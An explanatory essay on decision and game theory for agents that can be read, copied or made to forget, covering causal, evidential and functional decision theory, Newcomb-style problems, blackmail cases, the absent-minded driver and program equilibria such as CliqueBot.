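# How an agent should choose when its code can be read, when it faces a copy of itself, and when it forgets its past choices

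## The three situations and the concepts needed to analyse them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is not certain what its choice will lead to. Game theory extends this to several agents, when how well each does depends on what the others choose. Theorists in both fields have mostly had in mind an agent whose thoughts nobody else can read, who decides once, and who remembers the decision afterwards.

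Not every agent fits that description. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that AI agents differ in some ways from the agents game theorists have traditionally studied. For example, it is generally easy to run several copies of an AI agent, erase its memory or inspect its source code (Kovarik, 2024). The agent also doesn't have to be software. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that one company can read another's bylaws much as one program can read another's code.

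### A lender, two copies and a driver

Suppose a borrower uses a program to decide, on the due date, whether to repay a loan. Before any money moves, the lender's program reads the borrower's program and makes the loan only if the code shows that it will be repaid. Let the loan be worth 3 to the borrower and repaying it cost 1. On the due date the borrower already has the money, so keeping it is better by 1 than repaying it. But a borrower whose program would keep the money never receives the loan. The usual way to evaluate a choice is to vary it while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed, but here the lender's behaviour depends on the borrower's code.

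Two firms might buy the same negotiating program and use it against each other. The two runs exchange no messages and neither affects the other, but if they start from the same inputs and the program uses no random numbers, they will do the same thing. Ordinary decision theory treats a choice as an event in one place, whereas here one computation determines what both sides do.

The last case involves only one agent. A driver going home at night has to leave the motorway at a particular exit, but the exits all look alike, and he knows that at any of them he won't remember whether he has already passed one. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, made this absent-minded driver a standard puzzle. The case violates the assumption that an agent knows which choices it has already made.

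### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of what follows needs only one small game. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Defecting changes neither payoff. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff of the player who picks the row.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
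|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four numbers. Any four numbers would work if a lone defector gets the most, followed by each of two cooperators, then each of two defectors, and then a lone cooperator. The numbers are utilities, so they already include everything the player cares about. A player who cared about what happened to the other player would have different numbers and might not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

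One option *strictly dominates* another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating here, because it gives 3 rather than 2 if the other player cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 if the other player defects. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

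Players may also randomise. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each option, and the player's *expected utility* is then the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If one player cooperates with probability p and the other, independently, with probability q, the first player can expect

3q − p,

which is the gift of 3 times the chance of receiving it, less the cost of 1 times the chance of paying it. However large q may be, the player does best by setting p to zero.

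The same expression gives the *minimax value*, the lowest payoff the other player can force on someone who replies as well as possible. The best reply to any given q is to defect, which earns 3q. The other player can reduce this to 0 by setting q to 0, so the minimax value is 0. No threat can push a player below that, because defecting always earns at least 0.

Dominance and Nash equilibrium both assume that the other player's action stays fixed when one's own changes, which is not true in the loan case. Showing that defecting dominates involves comparing the two numbers within each column, and this comparison is useful only if the column stays the same when the row changes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) warns that theorists developed Nash equilibrium and similar concepts without mutual transparency in mind. When players submit programs that read one another,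 changing one program may change the other's action. When two runs of the same program have the same inputs, p and q are the same number, so 3q − p becomes 2p, which rises with p instead of falling. This arithmetic does not settle what either run ought to do, because it leaves open whether an agent may treat the other run's probability as something it is choosing.

### Causal, evidential and functional decision theory

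Dominance reasoning can mislead even when there are no copies and no readers of code. In an example from the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. If she will pass, she would rather not have studied (5 against 1), and if she will fail, she would also rather not have studied (−2 against −8), so not studying dominates. But she has a 90 per cent chance of passing if she studies and a 20 per cent chance if she does not, so the expected value of studying is 0.1 and that of not studying is −0.6. Everyone agrees that the dominance argument fails here because whether she passes is not independent of whether she studies, but they disagree about which kind of independence such an argument needs.

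An agent who follows *causal decision theory* (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, and holds fixed everything that the act does not cause. Suppose that act A leads to outcome O₁ if the world is in state S₁, to O₂ in state S₂, and so on. With U for utility, the expected utility of A is

EU(A) = U(O₁) · P(S₁ // A) + … + U(Oₙ) · P(Sₙ // A),

where P(S // A) is the probability that S would obtain if the agent were to do A. For any state that the act has no influence on, this is just the agent's ordinary probability for that state.

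An agent who follows *evidential decision theory* (EDT) chooses the act on condition of which the expected outcome is best. The formula differs only in its probabilities:

EU(A) = U(O₁) · P(S₁ | A) + … + U(Oₙ) · P(Sₙ | A).

P(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability, the confidence the agent would have in S if it learned that it does A. It can differ from the agent's prior confidence in S even when A has no influence on S.

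The chapter separates the two theories using a partner who thinks much as the agent does, so that the agent is 80 per cent confident they will choose alike. With the standard payoffs, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4 under EDT and defecting is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so EDT recommends cooperating. The two options are equal under EDT when the chance of a match is two thirds. Under CDT, the partner cooperates with some probability q that the agent's act does not alter. Cooperating is then worth 3q − 1 and defecting 3q, so defecting is better by 1 whatever the value of q. Evidential theorists object that CDT ignores good information about what the partner will do. Causal theorists reply that cooperating for this reason gives the agent good news without bringing about anything good. Philosophers have argued over this for more than fifty years, without agreement, in connection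 with Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has filled a box according to a forecast of the agent's choice.

*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is a later proposal, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out at length in *Functional Decision Theory*. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. For each possible output, it considers what would happen if the procedure gave that output and everything that depends on it changed to match.

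Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. In their example, two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both add 6288 and 1048, and both show 7336, though neither affects the other. Someone who imagines the sum coming out differently should imagine a different number on both displays. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated, and making one green would leave the other pink. In FDT, unlike in EDT, it therefore matters *why* two choices match. Against an exact copy, FDT compares 2 with 0 and favours cooperation, as EDT does. Against the partner with the 80 per cent match, FDT's answer depends on whether the partner is going through the same reasoning as the agent or merely resembles it in some unrelated way.

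A deterministic procedure could not have given a different output, just as the sum could not have been 7337. An agent who follows FDT therefore has to reason about logical impossibilities, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there is no satisfactory account of how to do so. They say that perhaps the theory's largest open problem is how to work out, from observation and experiment, what depends on a computation. CDT is better developed here, because there are worked-out methods for inferring causes. In everyday cases, where the agent's act is correlated only with things that it causes, the agent should do the same thing under all three theories.

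### Acts and policies

A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does, possibly at random, in every situation it may meet. Game theorists usually call it a strategy. One can judge a policy *ex ante*, which means before anything has happened and before the agent knows which situation it is in, or judge a single act when the agent takes it, given what it has learned by then.

In the loan case, the two judgements conflict. Ex ante, the policy of repaying is worth 3 − 1 = 2 and the policy of keeping the money is worth 0, because the lender turns away a borrower with that policy. On the due date, with the money in the account, the act of repaying leaves the borrower with 2 and the act of keeping the money leaves 3. All four numbers are correct, but people disagree about whether a rational agent should compare policies or acts on the due date. In most of ordinary life this disagreement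 doesn't matter, because when an agent chooses in private and forgets nothing, each act in the best policy still looks best when the time comes to do it.

This distinction is separate from the one between CDT, EDT and FDT, although the two interact. A CDT agent that writes its own program before the lender reads it will write one that repays, because at that point the code causes the loan. If the question first comes up on the due date, the same agent keeps the money. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that ranks policies, and rank acts in their paper only because the difference does not affect their examples.

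### Forgetting, on a decision tree

The driver's problem is easier to follow when drawn as a tree. Each decision point is a node, each option is a branch, and each way the journey can end has a payoff. The tree below presents an example from *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) as a road with three exits, where only the last exit is correct.

```
 start
   |
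 node 1 --continue--> node 2 --continue--> node 3 --continue--> 1
   |                    |                    |
  exit                 exit                 exit
   |                    |                    |
   0                    0                   10

 (nodes 1, 2 and 3 form one information set)
```

An *information set* is a group of decision nodes that the agent cannot tell apart. Every node in the set must offer the same options, or the agent could tell the nodes apart by their options. The driver may know the whole map, including the payoffs, but he does not know which of the three nodes he is at.

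*Imperfect recall* means that the agent forgets something it once knew or did. To test for it, we list, for each node, the information sets the agent has passed through on the way there and what it chose at each. The agent has perfect recall at an information set exactly when all the nodes in the set have the same list. The driver's list is empty at node 1, has one "continue" at node 2 and has two at node 3, so his recall is imperfect. Ignorance alone does not make recall imperfect. Someone who never saw how a coin landed cannot tell the heads node from the tails node, but has the same list at both and has forgotten nothing.

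*Absentmindedness* is imperfect recall in which a single course of events passes through the same information set more than once. The driver's road is an example, because he must go through nodes 1 and 2 to reach node 3. Suppose instead that he had taken one of two roads out of town, each with a single junction, and at the junction could not remember which. His recall would be imperfect, but he would not be absentminded, because no journey would pass through that information set twice. Some formal treatments rule out absentmindedness from the start. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025), for example, proposes the name "Heraclitus property" for the requirement that no path cross an information set twice. The paper adds that a story like the driver's need not be contradictory just because a given formalism cannot represent it.

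The same drawing can represent copies. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) notes that when users start many instances of one program, it can be useful to treat them as a single agent that acts at each node without the information it had at the others.

Forgetting also changes what randomising can do. With perfect recall, an agent with no opponent never strictly gains by it, because some policy without randomness does at least as well. On the three-exit road, the policies without randomness are to exit always, which earns 0, and to continue always, which earns 1. "Continue twice, then exit" would earn 10, but the driver cannot carry it out. Suppose instead that at each exit he continues with probability c, making a fresh random draw every time. His ex ante expected utility is

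10c²(1 − c) + c³,

and this is greatest at c = 20/27, about 0.74, where it comes to roughly 1.83.

The driver needs to make a fresh draw at each intersection. If he tossed a coin once, before setting out, to choose between "always exit" and "always continue", he could never expect more than 1. Game theorists call a single draw that selects a complete plan a *mixed strategy*, and a rule that draws anew whenever it reaches an information set a *behavioural strategy*. The two are equivalent with perfect recall, so the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player acts once, gives no reason to distinguish them. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) stress that the equivalence fails with imperfect recall, and regard the behavioural strategy as the more natural of the two for an agent that forgets.

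## Choosing when a predictor has already read you

In the loan example, the lender is a predictor who reads the borrower without being read in return. Robert Nozick published the best-known problem of this one-sided kind in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb.

### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only box B, which philosophers call one-boxing, or take both, which they call two-boxing. Earlier, a predictor with a good record studied the agent and forecast its choice. She put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to one-box, and otherwise left it empty. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes.

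Let r be the probability that the forecast is right. Assume that it is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers, and that utility is proportional to money. Under EDT, taking only box B is worth r × 1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth 1,000 + (1 − r) × 1,000,000, since the agent gets the thousand for certain and the million only if the predictor was wrong. One-boxing is therefore better when

r × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − r) × 1,000,000,

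which simplifies to r > 0.5005. A predictor who does slightly better than a coin toss is good enough. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two prizes, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, puts it at 0.55 when the ratio is 10 instead of 1,000. At 99 per cent accuracy, one-boxing is worth $990,000 under EDT and two-boxing is worth $11,000.

Under CDT, the predictor's accuracy makes no difference. The agent assigns some probability p to box B being full, and its choice does not change p, so one-boxing is worth p × 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth 1,000 more. FDT and EDT agents both take one box, but for different reasons. If the predictor modelled the FDT agent's reasoning, her forecast depends on the conclusion that reasoning reaches, so the agent expects box B to be full if it decides to take one box and empty if it decides to take both.

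Nozick thought the puzzle needed a nearly infallible predictor, and presumed that at 60 per cent accuracy everyone would take both boxes. Neal doubts this, and points out that later authors often use 90 or 95 per cent accuracy.

The EDT calculation also assumes that the agent knows nothing else that bears on the forecast. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game show with a forecaster who is right 99 per cent of the time. One contestant is a philosophy student, and the forecaster asked her only whether she was one. If she knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, she can work out that box B is empty before she chooses. She then learns nothing more about the box from her choice, so she should take both even under EDT. Neal thinks that two-boxing is right against any predictor who relies on statistics about groups of people. He argues that near-perfect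 accuracy would require a predictor who simulates the agent's thoughts, which changes the problem.

### Transparent boxes and Parfit's hitchhiker

In another version of the problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B if and only if she expects the agent to leave box A behind when it sees that both are full. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) trace this version to Gibbard and Harper. Suppose the agent sees $1,000 in box A and $1,000,000 in box B.

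CDT again recommends taking both boxes, and so does EDT. The agent already knows that the million is there, so leaving the thousand gives it no further evidence of that, and it compares $1,001,000 for taking both with $1,000,000 for leaving the thousand. An FDT agent leaves the thousand. It asks what its procedure should output when the input is "both boxes full", which is what the predictor forecast. At 99 per cent accuracy, an agent that leaves the thousand when box B is full and takes it when box B is empty can expect $990,010 before it sees the boxes. An agent that always takes both can expect $11,000. But when both boxes are full, the FDT agent still turns down $1,000 that it can see and could take.

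Derek Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000, which the agent can pay only after arriving. The driver cannot enforce payment, but she is good at telling whether the agent would pay, and she gives the lift only if she thinks it would. Yudkowsky and Soares value survival at $1,000,000 and make the driver 99 per cent accurate. Once in the city, the agent has nothing to gain by paying, so an agent following CDT or EDT would keep the money. The driver probably foresees this and leaves it in the desert. An FDT agent would pay, so it probably gets the lift.

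How well must the driver read people for paying to be the better policy? Count death as 0 and let r be the chance that she reads the agent correctly, whichever kind of agent it is. An agent that would pay gets the lift with probability r and ends up with 999,000. An agent that would not pay gets it with probability 1 − r and ends up with 1,000,000. Paying is the better policy when

r × 999,000 > (1 − r) × 1,000,000,

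which means r > 0.50025. In general, if the favour is worth V and repaying it costs c, the threshold is V/(2V − c). In the loan example V is 3 and c is 1, so the lender's program has to be right more than 60 per cent of the time. The required accuracy rises towards certainty as the repayment approaches the value of the favour.

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that many people would pay the driver but would take both transparent boxes, although the two problems are equivalent. They suggest that seeing the money and feeling ungrateful for cheating a rescuer may influence people's answers. If so, intuitions about the hitchhiker are weak evidence for FDT. Someone who would feel bad about cheating the driver has a reason to pay under any of the theories, and isn't facing the problem as stated.

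### Binding oneself beforehand

Suppose a CDT agent hears about Newcomb's problem before the predictor has studied the agent, and can buy a device that will force it to take one box. The purchase will affect what the predictor finds. At 99 per cent accuracy, an agent with the device expects $990,000 and an agent without it expects $11,000, so a CDT agent would pay up to $979,000 for it. If the offer comes after the predictor has finished, the agent would pay nothing.

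An EDT agent does not need the device when box B is opaque. When the boxes are transparent, it would pay for the device at any time before it looks. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it would also pay for a blindfold, and they count this against EDT because they hold that a rational agent should never expect free information to make it worse off. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, a CDT agent changes its mind when it can no longer causally affect what is in the box, and an EDT agent does so when its choice stops being evidence about what is in the box.

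Offers of this kind also help distinguish Newcomb's problem from the similar-looking *smoking lesion* problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Defenders of CDT have argued that one-boxing is as pointless as giving up smoking in this case, because neither act changes the thing the agent cares about. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a CDT agent would choose to bind itself in advance to take one box, since the predictor responds to what the agent is going to do, but would see no point in binding itself not to smoke, since that would not affect the lesion.

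A software agent could rewrite its own code instead of buying a device, much as the CDT borrower writes a program that repays if the lender has not read it yet. The rewritten agent would still take both boxes against any predictor who had looked before the change. Some causal theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept that it can be rational to change one's mind over time in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a sign that CDT is the wrong theory, since it recommends its own replacement. An FDT agent acts as it would have bound itself to act, without needing to bind itself first.

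That rule must specify when the agent chooses its policy. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a CDT agent that follows whatever policy it would have chosen at its first decision. On Thursday it decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday the predictor studies it, and on Saturday it faces the boxes. One-boxing is the better policy on Thursday, because the predictor has not yet studied the agent, so the agent takes one box. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision comes on Saturday and it takes both boxes. It is hard to believe that a decision about a peppermint should change how many boxes the agent takes.

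David Gauthier had already argued, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), that an agent should judge its dispositions before its acts. He compared a *straightforward maximiser*, which does whatever is best for itself at each moment, with a *constrained maximiser*, which cooperates with those it expects to cooperate in return and defects against everyone else. If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, two constrained maximisers who meet in the Prisoner's Dilemma get 2 each, while a straightforward maximiser gets 0 because constrained maximisers recognise it and defect. A purely self-interested agent that could choose its disposition would therefore choose to be constrained, and would keep agreements with others of the same kind. Gauthier added that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when the act leaves the agent worse off.

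He did not think that people are really transparent. He called them *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Suppose that a share s of the population is constrained, that two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability a, and that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one with probability b. In all other meetings both players defect. With the standard payoffs, a constrained maximiser expects 2sa − (1 − s)b and a straightforward one expects 3sb, so constraint pays when

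a/b > 1 + 1/(2s).

If half the population is constrained, a has to be more than twice b. If only a tenth is, a has to be more than six times b.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz notes that FDT closely resembles Gauthier's proposal. Both depend on the inference that an act is rational if it comes from a good disposition, which many philosophers reject. They think it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally later, much as it can be rational to take a pill that causes temporary madness if someone pays you enough to take it.

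### Why two-boxers are not rich

One-boxers argue that if two-boxing were the rational way to pursue money, two-boxers would be rich. Everyone in Newcomb's problem wants only money, yet one-boxers nearly always leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand.

David Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had the chance to be rich. A two-boxer who finds box B empty leaves with $1,000, and would have left with nothing by taking only box B. A one-boxer who finds it full could have had $1,001,000 by taking both. On this view, people should be judged by how they chose among the options they had, and one-boxers' wealth doesn't show that they chose rationally, because the predictor reserves the large prize for people she expects to choose irrationally.

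Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can reward a bad theory. A predictor could give a million dollars to anyone who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, and this would not make alphabetical choice rational. They think Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reach that decision. They call a problem *fair* if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in it, not on which theory the agent holds, and they claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems. They admit they have no precise definition of fairness.

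Schwarz objects that a causal theorist will not regard Newcomb's problem as fair even in this sense, since the outcome also depends on what is in box B, which the agent can't control. So the appeal to fairness depends on the point in dispute. Lewis holds the contents of the boxes fixed and compares what one person would get from each choice, whereas one-boxers compare people whose boxes differ because the people differ. Both comparisons are correct, and the payoffs don't determine which one a rational agent should use. The argument from riches also counts against EDT, because EDT agents end up as poor as CDT agents in the transparent version.

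Philosophers remain divided over whether to take one box or both. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 39 per cent of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards taking both, and about 31 per cent towards taking one. The rest gave other answers, such as being undecided or not knowing the problem well enough.

### An offer that costs a causal decision theorist money

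Oesterheld and Conitzer constructed a case in which a CDT agent loses its own money on average, whereas two-boxers in Newcomb's problem only miss out on a larger prize. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both know that her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time, and he cannot randomise his choice in a way that she can't predict.

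Whichever box he buys, it contains $3 with probability 0.25. His expected gain is

0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25,

and the seller can expect to make 25 cents. He would do better to walk away, which is what EDT recommends. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that other one-boxing theories agree, including FDT as presented by Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, its statement in a peer-reviewed journal.

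Under CDT the buyer ignores what his purchase would reveal about the box, and uses the probabilities he had beforehand. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy box 1 and box 2, and p₀ his probability that she expected him to buy neither. Box 1 contains money unless she expected him to buy it, so he thinks it is full with probability p₀ + p₂. For box 2 the probability is p₀ + p₁. The two add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more, and that box looks worth at least

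0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50.

He therefore buys a box, expecting to gain at least 50 cents. As soon as he has paid, he takes his own choice into account, sees that the box is probably empty, and wishes he had bought the other one.

A second version makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer for 20 cents. He knows he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance. On Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event, and he expects to lose 25 cents on it on average. So he pays the 20 cents, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

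The seller needs only a small advantage, so her scheme could work even if, as a causal theorist might object, nobody could predict a real CDT agent this well. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can fill the boxes with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε), and the buyer will still buy and lose on average. She can predict a deterministic program perfectly if she has its source code. Tossing a coin helps the buyer only if the seller cannot tell that he is tossing it. If she can, she may leave both boxes empty whenever he does.

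Another reply is to accept the recommendations and deny that choices made on different days must be consistent. The same theorist already accepts that a CDT agent should bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction and take both boxes afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that in Newcomb's problem the agent loses its influence over the box between those two points. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. This reply also doesn't address the first version, which involves only one choice.

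The theorist could instead revise CDT. One revision allows only *ratifiable* choices, meaning those that still look best once the agent knows that it is making them. None of the three options passes this test unless the buyer can randomise unpredictably. Another revision has the agent follow the policy it would have chosen on Monday. That agent would refuse to pay the 20 cents, but it would still buy a box in the single-choice version. A more promising revision gives the buyer a range of probabilities instead of one set, and has him judge each option by the least favourable of them. Such a buyer declines both boxes here and still takes both in Newcomb's problem. The example therefore counts heavily against CDT in its usual form, but someone can accept that and still favour two-boxing. Oesterheld and Conitzer, who are critics of CDT, worked out these replies for its defenders, who might put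 them differently.

### Threats against a readable agent

Being readable helps the hitchhiker because it lets the driver trust a promise, but it can also expose an agent to blackmail. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if published. She can start a program that will publish it unless the agent pays her $1,000 within a day, and she cannot stop the program herself. She gains $1,000 if the agent pays and loses $1,000,000 if it refuses, so the threat is worth making only if she is more than 99.9 per cent sure of being paid. She could rarely be that sure of an ordinary victim, but she can be if she reads in the agent's code that it will pay.

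Once the letter has arrived, the agent has to choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. A CDT or EDT agent pays, and the blackmailer, who has read the agent, knows that it will. An FDT agent refuses, reasoning that if its procedure refused such letters, the blackmailer would probably not have sent one.

The calculation depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose she always threatens agents who would pay, and threatens an agent who would refuse with probability e. A policy of paying costs $1,000, and a policy of refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, so refusing is better when e is below 0.1 per cent. At an error rate of 0.09 per cent, the policy of refusing costs $900 on average, so the FDT agent refuses even after receiving the letter, when it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost it $1,000,000. If the error rate were 0.11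 per cent, the agent would pay.

A different letter gets money from EDT agents but not from CDT or FDT agents. An agent has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether it does writes to her only in two cases, either when the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter, or when it has termites and she will not pay. Given that she has the letter, paying is excellent evidence that the house is sound, so an EDT agent pays. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites, so an agent with this policy has them just as often as anyone else, and also loses $1,000 whenever the house is sound.

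### Is it rational to refuse once the threat has come?

Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, finds FDT's advice to refuse blackmail insane. To make the point, he lowers the price. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer who very rarely misjudges people, and you will never be in such a position again. Refusing can't deter anyone. If you were known to refuse, you probably wouldn't have received the threat, but you have received it and can't avoid it now. Schwarz concedes that this is a clash of intuitions that neither side can settle from neutral premises.

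Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who follow CDT lose a dollar and those who follow FDT lose everything. FDT agents do better only if we also count the threats they never receive. A reader replied in the comments that the cases where CDT does better are, by construction, much rarer than those where FDT does better. Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he did not think this was the right test. He would ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them.

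One of Schwarz's examples is meant to count against FDT even on average. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born, so as an FDT agent he has children and is miserable. A CDT agent in his place has none and is happier. The reader answered that the chain of fathers must start with someone who had no such reason, so the story is inconsistent. This objection works if every son is certain to choose as his father did, but Schwarz said only that this was likely.

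*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a starker case. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right-hand box. If she had predicted that you would take the left-hand box, she would have put no bomb in it. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and you are the last person in the universe, so nobody will respond to your choice. FDT recommends taking the left-hand box. MacAskill holds that an agent that knows the exact outcome of each option should take the best one, and that any plausible decision theory must respect this.

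Before the prediction is made, the policy of taking the left-hand box will almost certainly save $100, and it leads to a horrible death with a probability of 1 in 10²⁴. It is the better policy unless that death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of the critique, defends the recommendation on these grounds. He favours *updateless decision theory*, a relative of FDT that ranks policies by the probabilities the agent had at the outset. He thinks a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it. In this one, the predictor almost never leaves a bomb for someone who would take the left-hand box, and the critique judges the agent only in the rare case where it does.

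MacAskill answers that early probabilities are a poor guide once you have better information. If you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then learned that you prefer hummus, you should order hummus. Demski replies that a policy can already be "order whichever I turn out to like", which is also the best policy by the early probabilities. That answers the sandwich example, but in the bomb case the best policy requires an act that the agent knows will be disastrous. Another commenter points out that the story leaves open what the predictor showed her simulation of you. If the simulation saw no bomb, you can take the left-hand box when it is empty and the right-hand box when the left one holds the bomb, without any sacrifice.

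MacAskill also doubts that FDT supports one-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and that the predictor looks only at nationality. She has not modelled anyone's reasoning, so FDT seems to treat the link between her prediction and the agent's choice as a mere correlation and to recommend taking both boxes. Cases range continuously from this predictor to one who simulates the agent, so a tiny change somewhere in that range would have to reverse FDT's recommendation. Demski suggested that FDT's defenders could accept two-boxing against the predictor who looks at nationality. MacAskill replied that the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because the original case for one-boxing did not seem to depend on how the predictor made her prediction. A related dispute, over when two systems run the same algorithm,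 is sharpest for exact copies.

Both critics agree that an agent can benefit from being disposed to refuse threats and keep promises. MacAskill would apply CDT separately to acts and to dispositions. On his view, it can be right to become someone who cooperates even though each act of cooperation is a mistake. Schwarz would change what the agent wants and keep its decision theory the same. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer, and one that cares about other people will cooperate with them. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems almost never arise in a world like ours.

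## Programs that compare each other's source code

In the loan example, the lender's program reads the borrower's code, but not the other way around. If both programs could read each other's code, each program's behaviour could depend on the other's code. Game theorists call this a *program game*.

### Program games and program equilibrium

In a program game, each player of an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Neither player sees the other's program before submitting. Each program then receives the other's source code and returns an action, possibly chosen at random, and the players get the payoffs that the original game assigns to those actions.

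Write A(B) for the action that program A returns when it reads program B, and u₁ for player 1's payoff in the original game. If player 1 hands in A and player 2 hands in B, player 1 receives

U₁(A, B) = u₁(A(B), B(A)),

averaged over any randomness in the programs. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs such that no player gains by handing in a different one. With two players, this means that U₁(A′, B) is no greater than U₁(A, B) for any program A′ that player 1 could have handed in, and that the same holds for player 2.

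When a player considers changing its program, this definition holds the other player's program fixed but lets the other player's action vary. Even a CDT agent accounts for its program's effect on the other player's action, as it does when it writes its program before the lender reads it. But neither player may change programs once the reading has begun.

Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the term in *Program Equilibrium*. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to open their own disk space to public use, and each would most like to keep theirs closed while the other opens theirs. Preston McAfee had already described the central idea in an unpublished 1984 article. Howard (1988) reached it independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and learned of McAfee's article just before his own paper went to print. Ariel Rubinstein presented it again in a 1998 book on bounded rationality.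 Oesterheld (2022) points out in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that all four relied on the same kind of program.

### CliqueBot

Howard called the program MIRROR, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls it CliqueBot. It is four lines long:

```
1  if other_program = my_program then
2      return Cooperate
3  end if
4  return Defect
```

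Line 1 compares the source code of the two programs character by character, without running the other program or predicting what it will do. If the texts are identical, line 2 returns "cooperate" and the program stops. Otherwise the program skips to line 4 and defects. Tennenholtz traces the trick to John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read.

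Suppose player 2 hands in CliqueBot. Player 1's options, with the standard payoffs, are as follows.

| Player 1 hands in | Player 1's program | Player 2's CliqueBot | Player 1 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | cooperates | cooperates | 2 |
| Any other program that defects here | defects | defects | 0 |
| Any other program that cooperates here | cooperates | defects | −1 |

Randomising does not help either, because a different program that cooperates with probability p gets −p on average. If one player hands in CliqueBot, the other can do no better than hand it in too. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate, even though they play only once.

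Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 0 against one that always defects. So letting programs read each other makes cooperation possible but doesn't rule out defection. Always defecting is no longer a dominant strategy, though, because it earns 0 against CliqueBot, whereas a copy of CliqueBot earns 2 against it.

Howard imagined a tournament with five copies of each of these two programs, in which every entrant meets every other once. With the standard payoffs, every defector finishes with 0 and every CliqueBot with 8, from its four meetings with other CliqueBots. He also showed that a small group of other programs could not exploit a population of CliqueBots.

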